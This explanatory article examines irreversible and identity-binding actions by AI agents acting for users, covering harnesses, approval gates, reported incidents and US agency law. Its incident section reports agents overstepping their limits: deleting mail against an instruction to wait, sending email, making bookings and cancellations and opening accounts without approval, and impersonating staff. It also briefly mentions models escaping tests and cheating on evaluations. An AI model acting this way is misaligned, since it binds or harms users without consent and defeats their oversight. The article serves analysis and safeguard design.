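# Irreversible and identity-binding actions by AI agents acting for a user

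## What it means for software to act in a person's name

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as sending an email, filling in a form or paying a bill. The person it acts for is its principal, which for most consumer products means the user. Actions cause particular trouble when they are irreversible or identity-binding. An action is irreversible if nobody the user can turn to can undo its effects, or make up for them, at a bounded cost. An action is identity-binding if other people may treat it as the user's own statement, promise or decision. Sending a resignation email can be both, while some actions, such as reading a web page, are neither.

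These properties matter more now that companies sell agents that work inside people's mail, shopping and messaging accounts. The steps between the user's instruction and the act determine where a mistake can enter and where someone could stop it.

### From an instruction to a tool call

Suppose a user types, "Tell my manager I'm leaving at the end of the month." A language model by itself can only write the message. To turn the model into an agent, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the arguments it takes. The model can then reply with a tool call, which is a structured request to run one function, such as "send email", with the recipient, subject and text filled in. The request has no effect until other software carries it out. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says the model "never runs anything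 on its own".

The harness is the software that receives the request. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* describes it as an environment around the model that lets it use outside tools, remember past interactions and carry out multi-step tasks. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, explains the loop that the company's coding agent runs. Agents that handle mail or shopping can use the same loop. The harness sends the model the user's message and the list of tools. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user without a tool call. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

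For the resignation, the agent might look up the manager's address, check the notice period in the employment contract, and then send the letter. The user learns that the manager has been told only from the agent's closing message, after the letter has been sent.

The time to stop an act is after the model requests it and before the harness executes it. At an approval gate, the harness holds a tool call until a person or a rule allows it. The gate has to be wherever the tool runs. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and that work has usually finished before the developer's application receives anything, so a gate in the developer's code would come too late.

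A gate can also use only the information available to it. An agent can call the same "send email" function to send lunch plans or a resignation, and only the arguments differ. When an agent operates a browser, the call may be just a click, which can open a menu or accept a contract.

The instructions users give agents are often loose. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, contrasts agents with ordinary software on this point. Pressing a "Buy" button leaves a clear record of what the person agreed to, but an agent that is forwarded a long email thread with a line of instruction has to work out both the task and how far its permission extends. For example, "Sort out my internet contract" could mean comparing offers or signing one.

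### Why the agent's acts look like the user's

Zhang and Xu (2026) observe in *Delegation Rights* that for much of the internet's history, the account holder was also the person operating the account. Anyone who received a message from an account could reasonably assume that its owner had written it. Agents weaken that assumption. Zhang and Xu describe an agent as a proxy inside the account that has no entitlement of its own and exercises privileges the user already holds. The platform's contract is still with the user.

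Current products can act through a user's own accounts. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a browser agent that reads pages, types, clicks and fills out forms "using your existing logins". The agent no longer needs the user's approval for every action; by default, a second, automated check compares each action with the original request. ChatGPT can also work in the user's regular Chrome browser, on sites where the user has already signed in, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. The August 2026 entry in OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Business* (2026), describes a plugin that reads a person's Apple Messages conversations and can prepare or send replies.

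Software can act in a user's name while the user isn't watching. OpenAI also offers a browser that runs on a remote computer, and its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that work can continue after the user closes the laptop. The user signs in to a website once, and the session persists for later tasks until it expires. ChatGPT pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

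South distinguishes two arrangements that look the same to the user. In impersonation, the agent uses the user's login, and the service cannot tell the two apart. In delegation, the agent presents a digital pass that identifies both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it, which leaves a record of which one acted. Delegation works when the service offers a channel built for software. An agent that clicks through a website bypasses that channel, and South considers its actions nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's.

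Some agents, however, now identify themselves to websites. For example, OpenAI signs the requests that its cloud browser sends, and some security services can verify the signature automatically. But the signature goes to the website's server, so a person who reads a post or opens an email sees only the user's name unless the website adds a label.

### Four acts to keep in mind

Four examples cover most of the difficulties.

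- **The resignation email.** The agent writes to the user's employer, from the user's own address, that the user is leaving.
- **The 12-month contract.** The agent signs in to the user's account with a service provider and accepts a plan that runs for a year. OpenAI suggests signing in to a utility account and comparing plans as a task for its cloud browser; acceptance may be only a page or two further on.
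- **The $500 payment.** The agent pays a merchant from the user's card. In one recent design, ChatGPT Wallet, the user first reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent never receives the real card number, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of the company's release notes. An agent in a shop account with a saved card could pay without any of those steps if nothing in the shop or the harness required them.
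- **The public post.** The agent publishes a message on a social network under the user's name, where anyone can read it.

### Four questions that people run together

When one of these acts goes wrong, people tend to complain that the agent should not have done it. That complaint can mean at least four things.

An action that an agent takes in a user's name can be unauthorised, meaning that it falls outside what the user's instruction allowed. A user who asks for a draft of a resignation letter has not asked the agent to send it. Technical permission does not make the action authorised, since the user may have connected the mail account months ago for some other purpose, and the harness will still run the call. A good outcome does not make an action authorised either. If the agent was told only to compare flights and spends $500 on the one the user would have chosen, the purchase was still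 unauthorised, even if the user is delighted.

Whether the act binds the user is a separate question, because it depends on people who never saw the instruction. The employer has an email from the employee's address and cannot know that the employee wanted only a draft. The employer also cannot treat the agent as the party that made the statement, since an agent does not commit itself to anything by drafting an email for its user, according to *Empty Commitments* (2026). If the resignation commits anyone, it commits the user. Whether the law would hold the user to it depends on separate rules.

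*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points out that permission to call a tool does not establish whether a mistake can be undone. It also separates reversibility from severity, since an act that someone can later put right may do serious harm in the meantime. The paper distinguishes restoration, which brings back the earlier state, from compensation, which makes up for the act but leaves some difference behind. Putting back yesterday's version of a file is restoration. Refunding the $500 is compensation, because the money returns perhaps a week later and the bank statement shows two extra entries.

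A user can restore a private file alone, but a promise is harder to undo because it is owed to someone else. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines this for an assistant that serves a whole team. If the assistant promises Alice that it will book a room, only Alice, a person she names, or someone authorised by the operator's policy can release it from the promise. A colleague cannot, and by default neither can Alice's manager. The paper covers promises the assistant itself makes, but the same structure fits promises made in a user's name, which the user cannot cancel alone. If the agent accepts the 12-month contract, a user who later says "I didn't mean it" is asking the provider for a release. A right to cancel changes this because it works like a release given in advance.

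Last, undoing an action often restores the record without removing all of the action's effects. People who read a public message may remember it after it is deleted, as Waghmare and Sufi note. A provider may cancel a contract but keep a fee. An employer may let an employee withdraw a resignation but still pass them over for the next promotion, or may already have offered the job to someone else. Undoing can also cause new damage. For example, restoring a saved copy of a shared file can erase what a colleague has added since.

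Whether a user authorised an action is a separate question from whether it can be undone or does harm. A user may approve every word of a public post, regret it an hour later and be unable to take it back. An unauthorised contract may do no harm if the user notices it in time.

### Why irreversible and binding are different properties

An action can be irreversible or identity-binding without being both. An agent that deletes a private file with no backup has done something irreversible, but it hasn't bound the user, because nobody else will treat the deletion as the user's word. An agent that accepts a contract with a right to cancel has committed the user, who can still get out by giving notice.

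The running examples are less clear-cut. The resignation is both binding and hard to reverse because the employer has received it and may rely on it, so taking it back requires the employer's cooperation. The $500 payment expresses a decision to buy, and how easily the user can recover the money depends on who has it. A shop that accepts returns is more likely to refund it than a stranger who has since closed the account. The public post promises nothing to anybody, but readers will take it as the user's statement, and the user can't undo their having read it. The contract binds the user equally before and after the cancellation period ends, but it is harder to get out of afterward.

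The distinction matters because each property calls for a different precaution. Backing up the private file before deleting it solves that problem completely, without the agent having to ask the user anything. A backup does not help with the contract, so the agent has to either request approval before accepting it or promptly tell the user afterwards that it has signed something and that the cancellation period has started.

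Companies' lists of sensitive actions do not always separate irreversible actions from those that bind the user. OpenAI separates them for its cloud browser, which is designed to ask for confirmation before actions that could be "hard to reverse" or that create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. For another ChatGPT browsing feature, OpenAI puts deleting data on the same list as making purchases and sending messages on the user's behalf. Anthropic's permissions guide for Claude in Chrome likewise has a single list of forbidden acts that includes purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions. A mixed list is a reasonable way to decide when to stop, but it gives little help with what to do next, since some entries call for a saved copy and others for the user's consent.

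### The kinds of evidence

Answering all four questions takes several kinds of evidence. Incident reports show that a given failure has happened, and sometimes how, but not how often. Legal texts bear on whom an act binds and what a person may take back, though it may be unclear how rules written before such agents existed apply to them. Formal definitions make "reversible" precise enough to apply to a particular tool call, but they don't guarantee that the backup or refund they assume will be available when needed. Product and protocol documents record which actions makers intend their software to hold for approval. Experiments measure how often agents overstep under set conditions, though the rates may differ in people's real accounts. Tests of gates and rollback show whether these protections work in the cases researchers tried. Studies of users can show what people want to approve and,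 when the studies observe behaviour as well as opinions, whether people read a request before they press "yes".

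## What reported incidents show

Few public reports of an agent overstepping record what the user typed. One exception involves Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who connected an open-source agent, OpenClaw, to her real email account in February 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she asked it to go through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting mail anyway and continued after she told it to stop. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

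Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a conversation with a shorter version once the whole is too long for the model to take in. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and she believed her instruction to wait disappeared in the process. She wasn't sure this was the full explanation. In a reply that appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

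The agent's own account doesn't establish whether Yue's theory is correct. When she asked whether it remembered her telling it not to act without approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", which contradicts her theory if taken literally. But her question had just restated the rule, so the model could have produced the same apology whether or not the rule was in its context during the deletions.

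Yue could restore the messages if OpenClaw moved them to a trash folder, but she would need a backup if it erased them. Her rule was a sentence in the conversation, so it worked only as long as the model still had it in context and followed it. An approval gate in the harness would have held each deletion even if the model had lost the rule.

### An email sent without asking

Several of the other consumer cases involve Instinct, a personal assistant that people text on iMessage or WhatsApp. Users can connect it to a credit card, a Google account, a password manager and Slack, according to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026). In August 2026, when Instinct was still in private access, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton reported that it had sent an email from her account without checking with her first.

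The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, summarises a TechCrunch report on the case in *Incident 1674*. Stanton called the email innocuous. The entry doesn't include her instruction or how she found out. She disconnected her email from the assistant, which prevents another such message but doesn't retrieve the one already sent. Instinct's operator, Spear Street Technology, later said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

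This incident did little harm, so the agent's overstep is easy to see separately from its consequences. Vogel (2026), who heads an AI governance organisation, warns in the opinion piece *EqualAI CEO* that someone could lose a job, a marriage or a lawsuit because of the next such email.

Disconnecting an account may not stop an assistant from using data it has already copied. Another Instinct user, a founder named Vo, received a summary of her inbox hours after revoking the assistant's access to Google. The AI Incident Database attributes this to email data the assistant had retained, and notes that nobody has confirmed that it still had access to her Gmail account. Vogel mentions a third tester who couldn't get his data deleted.

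### Bookings and cancellations

The investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he ended up with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved, according to a Forbes report that Vogel retells. Direct Message News describes a similar mistake, in which a user asked for a flight's cancellation terms and Instinct cancelled the flight before showing what that would cost.

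Both users wanted information, but the agent carried out a transaction. One possible explanation for the flight incident is that the airline showed its terms only during the cancellation process, so an agent looking for them reached the final button. The report, which rests on one user's post on X, doesn't establish this.

Yeh's restaurant booking was reversible in a sense, at a price of $200. Many restaurants charge only for late cancellations, so a user who learns of a booking early enough may be able to cancel it for free. In the flight case, the user had to get the airline to reinstate the ticket or buy another, perhaps at a higher fare.

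Platforms sometimes penalise the user for an agent's behaviour. Direct Message News reports that Resy, a restaurant booking service, temporarily suspended one person's account after the AI agent Instinct flooded the service with reservation attempts. Resy treated the agent's behaviour as the account holder's, even though the agent had made no promise and published no statement. Until such a suspension ends, the user can't book a table on the platform by hand either.

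Tiarsmith (2026), in *He Just Wanted a Gym Reservation*, reports that an agent asked to book a place in a gym class took a shortcut its user, Andrew, had never approved, and that lawyers in several countries are arguing about who committed a crime. Giving up the place would not end that argument.

### Accounts opened and settings changed

Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his machine. It fixed the problem but also signed him up, without being asked, for services from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Smith (2026) also reports in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* that Posta wasn't sure what else the agent had touched.

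That uncertainty makes the case harder to put right than a single unwanted booking. A user can't close an account he hasn't discovered, and a new account may come with terms he has accepted without reading. Smith gives a milder example from the same company. The chief executive's husband asked Claude to fix his computer, and it also changed other settings without telling him. He found out days later.

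Solo.io told these stories to explain why it built a product that lets companies see what agents do on employees' laptops. Smith also presents a third executive's experience as an incident, though nothing had gone wrong. The executive wanted to leave an agent working overnight and worried that it might do something destructive. His worry is reasonable, but only the other two stories describe actual incidents.

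### Agents inside bank accounts

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from October, described outside agents operating in customers' accounts at large American banks. Usually the customer had given the agent access. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* quotes Mills's explanation that many cases are "just going to be customers giving their username or password" to an agent the bank hasn't vetted. Most banks require customers to log in themselves, so an agent with the customer's permission can still lack the bank's.

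Mills's sources also described agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Vogel gives the example of an agent that called a bank, without authorisation, to file a complaint. Neither Mills nor Vogel reports what the customer had asked the agent to do. A complaint could plausibly fall within "deal with this overdraft fee" but not within "check whether I paid a fee". It is also unclear whether the missing authorisation was the customer's or the bank's.

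Many banks can't tell whether a user directed what an agent did in an account, according to Mills, and one executive said it was hard to distinguish an agent with a customer's permission from one that had got in without it. A bank can see the login, the transfer or the call, but not the conversation in which the customer instructs another company's software. Reports of agents acting on their own in bank accounts therefore come partly from people who can't see the instructions. That makes the reports weaker evidence of overstepping than Yue's case, though they are good evidence that banks can't tell whether the customer or the agent made a decision.

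A customer who learns of an unwanted complaint can withdraw it, but the bank may still keep a record of the call. If the bank has already changed something in response, the customer also has to ask it to undo that change.

In response, Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them, Mills reports. Vogel adds that the chief executive of the brokerage Schwab said it was blocking unauthorised agents. Morgan Stanley also told Mills that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This could be consistent with its decision to block agents, since an agent that a customer has given access may not count as rogue. David Sacks, a White House adviser, sided with the customers, arguing that they had shared their data willingly and that these were "in no way cyberattacks".

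Most banks have authorised read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills. This would let an agent see balances and transactions but not move money, much as budgeting apps already do. It would prevent the $500 payment from inside the account, but not the phone call, which needs only a voice and enough personal details to pass for the customer or someone calling on the customer's behalf. Banks are also planning how to quickly secure customers' accounts or restore access to them after a serious failure.

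### Posts and published code

At Meta, an agent's unapproved action exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. The company classed the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest level, according to *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list of such failures by the software vendor Oso. The engineer involved later proposed that agents should ask users before acting on their behalf, and that Meta should label AI-written content more clearly on its internal forums. These proposals suggest that the incident began when colleagues mistook an AI-written forum post for a person's. Meta confirmed that nobody had mishandled user data.

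A clearer example of an agent speaking in a user's name comes from a research benchmark that SmarterArticles describes. An agent trying to diagnose a programming error had permission to consult a developer forum, but it posted a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account. The user could delete the post but not any copies other people might have made. The benchmark's starting cases came from social media, news reports, legal documents and research papers, so this one may not describe a real event.

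Oso also lists an incident in which a customer of Vercel, a web hosting company, reported unknown code in a team project. The agent had made up the ID number of a public code repository and deployed the code it found there without verifying the source. A team can take such code down once somebody notices it, but anything the code did while running may take longer to find and fix.

Some agents misuse a person's name without acting for that person. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff during an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. The agents reached no private data. Anyone who believed the impersonators' messages was mistaken about where they came from. The recipient of the email from Stanton's account was right about whose account it was and whose assistant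 had access to it, and wrong only about whether she had decided to write. An impersonated employee can deny any involvement, which is harder for Stanton because she had connected the assistant herself.

### How many incidents there are

The security firm Manifold launched a public record of agent incidents in late October 2026. Vogel reports that it lists 59 incidents since July 2025, 42 of them disclosed in the last four months of that period. The median incident took 70 days to become known, and security controls detected only 11 of them.

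The remaining 48 must have surfaced in some other way, which fits the cases above, where Yue watched her mail disappear and the Vercel customer noticed strange code. Vogel doesn't say whether the 70 days end when the affected person notices or when the public hears, and she doesn't give Manifold's rule for what counts as an incident. If users typically took ten weeks to notice, many would miss the deadline for cancelling a contract or disputing a charge. Those deadlines would matter much less if users noticed at once and the ten weeks were the time companies took to disclose.

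The recent surge is also hard to interpret, because more people were using agents and reporters were paying more attention to them. Because of the long delay, the newest incidents are probably missing from the record, so the true recent total is likely higher than 42.

Other counts are much larger. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data security software, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models. Neither total is an estimate of how often agents misuse their users' names, because Cyera's includes harm to companies' production systems and the laboratories' includes models escaping from tests and cheating on evaluations.

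The firms that keep such lists also have something to sell. Harff's *An AI agent leaked Instagram and Facebook user data* profiles Manifold Security, presumably the same firm, a San Diego startup whose software alerts developers when agents stray. The finding that existing controls caught few incidents helps sell that software. It may well be true, but it would be more credible if someone without a product to sell had done the count from the same reports.

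### The limits of case reports

A single well-documented case can show that a failure is possible. After Yue's case, nobody can safely assume that an agent will follow a plain instruction to wait. Her case also suggests how the failure happens, which engineers can test by filling an agent's memory and checking whether it still retains the instruction.

Reported cases can't show how often such failures occur, because nobody knows how many times agents acted properly. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that Meta's Muse system passed four million users soon after its release in September. If four million people each let an agent take one consequential action a day, and one action in a million went wrong, there would be four failures a day, or nearly 1,500 a year. A public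 list of 59 cases could mean that agents almost never overstep and the press catches most of the failures, or that agents overstep constantly and hardly anyone reports it.

The people in these reports are also unusual. Stanton and Yeh are investors, Posta is a technology executive and Yue works on AI alignment. They connected powerful assistants to their accounts early, and they had an audience when something went wrong. Someone with fewer followers who lost $200 to the same mistake would probably have paid without publicizing it. Vivid stories also spread more widely, and Yue running across the house to save her inbox is more memorable than a subscription that renews unnoticed for a year.

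Repeated coverage can make the evidence look more extensive than it is. The CBS article relays the Axios one, and Vogel's account of Instinct relies on TechCrunch and Forbes. Direct Message News reports that a man in Los Angeles paid $200 after Instinct booked a restaurant table without his authorisation. He may be Yeh, or a second person who paid the same amount after a similar booking. Anyone compiling a database has to decide whether to count one incident or two.

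The lack of the user's instruction is the biggest obstacle to judging whether an agent's action was authorised. Without it, a reader can see that an agent sent an email or called a bank, but can't tell whether it went beyond what the user had asked. Even organisations can struggle to recover this information. Vogel writes that when EqualAI took senior executives through a simulated crisis at an imaginary company, the company's records were too thin for them to reconstruct what an agent had done. Matias and Zhang argue for independent incident reporting, which would reduce the dependence on vendors and on people with large followings. To show whether an agent exceeded its authority, those reports would need to include the user's instruction and the agent's tool calls as well as the harm.

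## What agency law says about who is bound

If an AI assistant accepts a contract for a user who asked only for a comparison, either the user or the company that relied on the acceptance must bear the loss. Courts have dealt with this choice for centuries, because employees, brokers and relatives also exceed their instructions. The rules courts developed are called agency law. In the United States, the standard summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, whose core sections appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). American courts often follow the Restatement, although it is not a statute.

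Under its definition, an agency relationship begins when a principal shows, by words or conduct, that another person is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person agrees. Such words and conduct are called "manifestations", and most of the later rules depend on them.

One example can illustrate all of these rules. A user asks an assistant to compare internet plans. The assistant signs in to the user's account with a provider and accepts a plan that costs $60 a month for 12 months. The rules are easiest to follow if we first assume the assistant is human.

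### Four ways one person's act can bind another

An assistant has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the user wants it to take that action, and the belief is based on what the user has said or done. An instruction to compare plans doesn't authorize the assistant to accept one. "Sort out my internet contract" is less clear. If the user gave the same instruction last year and thanked the assistant for renewing the old plan, the assistant may reasonably take it as permission to renew again, though perhaps not to switch to a more expensive company. An unreasonable misreading doesn't create actual authority, even if it is honest.

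The provider usually doesn't know what the user told the assistant. Apparent authority protects a provider that reasonably believes the assistant may act for the user, if that belief can be traced to the user's own words or conduct. The casebook note *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief, while apparent authority depends on the third party's. If the user once told the provider, "My assistant handles my account with you," the provider could probably enforce the plan even if the user had privately told the assistant to sign nothing. The assistant's own claim to have permission to sign would not be enough.

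Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the user dismisses the assistant on Monday and the provider hasn't heard, an acceptance the assistant sends on Tuesday may still bind the user. Katie Jacobs Stanton was in a comparable position when she disconnected Instinct from her email, since disconnecting it didn't notify anyone it might have written to.

Estoppel covers some cases in which the user never indicated that the assistant had authority. The provider must have changed its position to its detriment because it justifiably believed the deal was on the user's behalf. The user must also have caused that belief intentionally or carelessly, or have known of it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. Sending an engineer to install a new line would probably count as a change of position, but only updating a database probably wouldn't.

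Ratification comes after the act. DeMott, in *Ratification*, defines it as a one-sided expression of the principal's assent to an act that the agent had no authority to perform. Effective ratification puts the principal in the same position as if the agent had had actual authority from the start. DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter (its lead drafter), calls the doctrine "somewhat ragged from the perspective of theory".

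Under Chapter 4 of the Restatement, a person can ratify an act in words, or by conduct from which others may reasonably assume consent. Ratification has to cover the whole act, so the user can't keep the plan's introductory discount and reject its 12-month term. It doesn't bind someone who lacked knowledge of a material fact and didn't realise they lacked it.

### When the user finds out and says nothing

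Suppose the provider's confirmation arrives on Saturday, and the user reads it, is annoyed, and does nothing. A day or two of silence is unlikely to amount to ratification. But if the user goes on using the faster connection for a month, with full knowledge of the price and the term, that probably is ratification, because the user is keeping the benefit of the deal.

The result could differ if the message read only "your plan has been updated", or if the assistant reported only that the internet contract had been arranged. A user who doesn't know about the 12-month term hasn't agreed to it by continuing to use the service.

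Estoppel can make the user liable sooner. If the confirmation also mentions that an engineer will come on Tuesday, the user knows that the provider is about to spend money because of a mistaken belief. The user could correct that belief with a short message on Sunday. A user who waits until the engineer has left may have to compensate the provider, even without ratifying anything.

Under section 1.04 of the Restatement, a person can have "notice" of a fact without knowing it, for example by having reason to know it. A user who leaves confirmation emails unread for weeks might therefore have notice for estoppel but lack the knowledge that ratification requires. A clear report from the assistant after the act gives the user a chance to object, but also makes the user more likely to be bound if they stay silent. The report should state the price, the term and the deadline for objecting.

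### Why software is not a legal agent

An AI agent that takes the human assistant's place is not an "agent" in the Restatement's legal sense. Agency is a relationship between persons, and section 1.04 limits persons to individuals, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations. Software can do neither, and it also can't give the consent that the definition requires, whatever text it produces when a user asks it to help. Kleinberger (2011) also states, in a textbook on agency and business organisations, that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary.

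An official comment to section 1.04 instead treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program that malfunctions unexpectedly has the same legal consequences for its user as any other malfunctioning instrument. The drafters wrote "at present", which left room for the law to change. They published the comment in 2006, before there were consumer programs that could take instructions in plain English and misunderstand them.

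Samir Chopra and Laurence White disagreed in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), proposing that the law treat sufficiently capable programs as agents of the people who use them, without necessarily making the programs legal persons. Supporters of this approach argue that the program's consent doesn't matter because the dispute is nearly always between the user and the third party, so a court needs to know what authority the user gave.

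Much recent scholarship borrows from agency law without depending on the outcome of this debate. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses it to identify problems of information, discretion and loyalty. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform. Kolt asks whether the instruction carries implicit limits, when the agent should return for consent, and whether it may delegate work to other agents. A court would ask much the same about a human broker. Kolt is less confident about the traditional remedies, since incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

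*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties who deal with an agent. Computer scientists and lawyers both recognise that instructions are incomplete, and both have methods for keeping an agent to what the principal wanted. But third parties decide whether to treat a message as the user's own.

### What changes when the software goes too far

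The two views lead to the same result when an agent follows its instructions, but to different results when it departs from them, such as when the user types "compare" and the software clicks "accept".

If the software counts as an agent, the user can rely on the instruction, and the provider has to show apparent authority, estoppel or ratification. If the software is an instrument, the acceptance is the user's own act, much as if the user had clicked the wrong button, and the provider doesn't have to prove authority. The user's defenses then come from contract law. Under section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, for example, a person who made a serious mistake about a basic assumption may be able to avoid the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcement would be unconscionable. A provider that receives an ordinary acceptance at its ordinary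 price has no reason to suspect a mistake.

The instrument view is therefore harsher on the user, at least in theory. In many real cases the difference would be smaller, because what the provider could reasonably have believed matters under both views. An agent that openly identifies itself as software could weaken the provider's position under either view, because the provider might then have reason to check what the agent was allowed to do, or to know that it had made a mistake.

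The agency rules fit poorly when an AI agent uses the user's own login. Apparent authority requires the provider to believe that another actor has permission to act for the user, but here the provider believes that the user is at the keyboard. Estoppel fits better because the provider need only believe that the transaction is on the user's account. The provider would still have to show that the user was careless or stayed silent, and that it changed its own position to its detriment.

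A human agent has a duty to stay within actual authority and can owe the principal compensation for breaching it. Software owes no duties and has no money, so calling it an agent would not give the user a useful claim against it. The user would have to sue the developer, probably under the product's terms or for defective design.

The instrument view is the better-supported description of American law today. Agency law still helps determine what an instruction permitted, a question the instrument view largely does not address.

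### Acts that need more than a general instruction

Under agency law, some acts require express permission, some require written permission, and a few can't be delegated at all.

Making a will is the standard example of an act that a person can't delegate. Under section 3.04 of the American Law Institute's text, an agent's performance of such an act does not count as the principal's. The Uniform Probate Code, a model statute on inheritance, does allow someone else to sign for the person making the will. But section 2-502 requires the signer to act in that person's conscious presence and at their direction, so the person making the will still makes the decision.

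Voting in an American public election works similarly. Section 208 of the Voting Rights Act lets voters who need help because of blindness, disability or inability to read or write choose someone to assist them, but the vote remains their own. Legal systems differ on which choices are too personal to hand over. British voters can appoint a proxy for a public election. In the United States, shareholders routinely appoint proxies to vote at company meetings.

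Other acts can be delegated, but only in writing. Under section 3.02 of the Restatement, if the law requires a signed record of an agent's authority, the principal usually isn't bound by a deal made without one. Section 2309 of California's Civil Code requires written authority for any contract that must itself be in writing, which under section 1624 includes agreements that by their terms won't be performed within a year. A 12-month internet plan that starts next week would seem to qualify, since it ends more than a year after acceptance. A typed instruction to an AI agent may well count as writing under the statutes on electronic records. Even without written authority, the principal can be bound if a third party reasonably relied on the principal's own indications of authority and changed its position.

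The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that most American states have adopted, has the most detailed list. A power of attorney is a document that lets one person manage another's affairs, often because of illness or old age. However general the document, section 201 withholds certain powers unless it grants them expressly. They include:

- making a gift
- creating, changing or revoking a living trust
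- changing who inherits an account or an insurance policy through a beneficiary designation
- creating or changing rights of survivorship in jointly owned property
- waiving the principal's right to certain survivor benefits, such as those under a retirement plan
- delegating the agent's authority to someone else.

The official comment explains that these acts are on the list because they put the principal's property and plans for inheritance at risk. A general power covers paying a $200 electricity bill but not making a $200 gift, because the principal gets nothing back for the gift.

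Civil-law systems require express authority for a broader range of acts. Under article 1988 of the French Civil Code, authority given in general terms covers only acts of administration, such as routine upkeep. An agent needs express authority to sell, mortgage or otherwise dispose of property. In Louisiana, whose private law has French and Spanish roots, article 2996 of the Civil Code requires express authority to acquire a thing as well as to sell one, although the principal doesn't have to describe the particular item. "Buy me a desk chair for under $500" would satisfy that rule, but "help me furnish my office" might not. Article 2997 also requires express authority to borrow money, settle a dispute or make a gift, among other acts.

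These lists come from different centuries and serve different purposes, but in all of them, the more an act gives away or depends on the principal's personal choice, the less a court will infer permission for it from general words. The principal may also never be able to correct several of the listed acts. A person usually can't fix a will or a beneficiary designation after it takes effect, because by then they are dead. Someone with advanced dementia can't object to a gift or ratify it.

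The lists mainly cover property and barely address reputation. None of them specifically covers a resignation email or a public post, although either could harm the user more than a small gift would.

These lists also don't apply directly to AI agents. Under the Power of Attorney Act an agent must be a person, and if software is only an instrument, its acts are the user's own and need no authority. The rule that protects principals from overreaching relatives would then not cover software that overreaches. This gap is the best argument for using the lists to guide product design, whatever courts decide. A developer could have an agent get a specific instruction before it gives something away or commits the user for a year, even if no statute requires it.

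### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The cases decided so far mostly concern companies and the software they provide. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare afterwards. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

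Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this argument in February 2024. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called it "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

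The decision supports treating software as an instrument, but it doesn't settle the internet-plan example. Moffatt won because the airline negligently gave a customer false information. An individual doesn't necessarily owe the same duty of care to every company their assistant contacts. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, considered a case about an AI agent acting for a consumer. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop at the user's direction. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

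*Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the arrangement that decided the case. The assistant took screenshots of the user's browser and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Only the user's browser communicated with Amazon.

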